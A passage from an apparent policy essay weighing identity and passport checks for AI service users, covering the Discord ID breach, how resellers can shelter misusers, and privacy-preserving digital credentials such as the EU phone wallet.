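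Thieves can also steal the documents. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic also relies on a contractor to hold users' documents. A company can limit what thieves can take by deleting the images once it has checked them, but then it has less to give investigators.

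Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have made most of these objections to age checks on websites, arguing that ID requirements exclude people without identity documents, end anonymous reading and speech, and create collections of data that attract thieves. Defenders of AI checks can answer that asking for a working exploit is not much like reading a website, and that biologists and bankers already accept similar checks. That answer works for narrow checks but is much weaker for a passport request that covers ordinary writing and conversation.

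A check that drives honest users to resellers can also help the misusers who move there. Suppose a reseller has 10,000 customers, 100 of them misusers, and a new passport rule sends it 20,000 honest ones. Misusers fall from 1% of its customers to about 0.3%, which makes them harder to find. The reseller now has three times as many customers whose payments can fund new accounts, and shutting it down would cut off far more people who did nothing harmful.

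### Proving less

Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce some of the burden on honest users. A government office or bank checks the person's passport once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When an AI company asks for proof, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing the name on it. The phone also sends a code generated from a secret key and the company's name. The code stays the same at that company, so a banned user can't simply open a new account, but it differs at every other company, so companies can't use it to combine their records on him. The EU's 2024 digital identity law requires member states to offer a phone wallet that can share single facts in a similar way, such as that the holder is over 18.

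These credentials would make a theft like Discord's much less serious, since the AI company would have no passports to lose. They don't help people without documents unless somebody they can reach, such as a university, is allowed to vouch for them. The credentials also may not persuade everyone to stay, since many people in Louisiana seem to have avoided Pornhub even though its age check hid their names.

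Some of the protection against misuse would also disappear. Companies couldn't share bans if each knew the same person by a different code, and police would have no name to follow up unless the issuer kept a sealed record that a court could open. Someone who passed the check on another person's behalf could lend out a phone as easily as an account. Casual misusers, who might give up rather than put their names on file, would have much less reason to stop.
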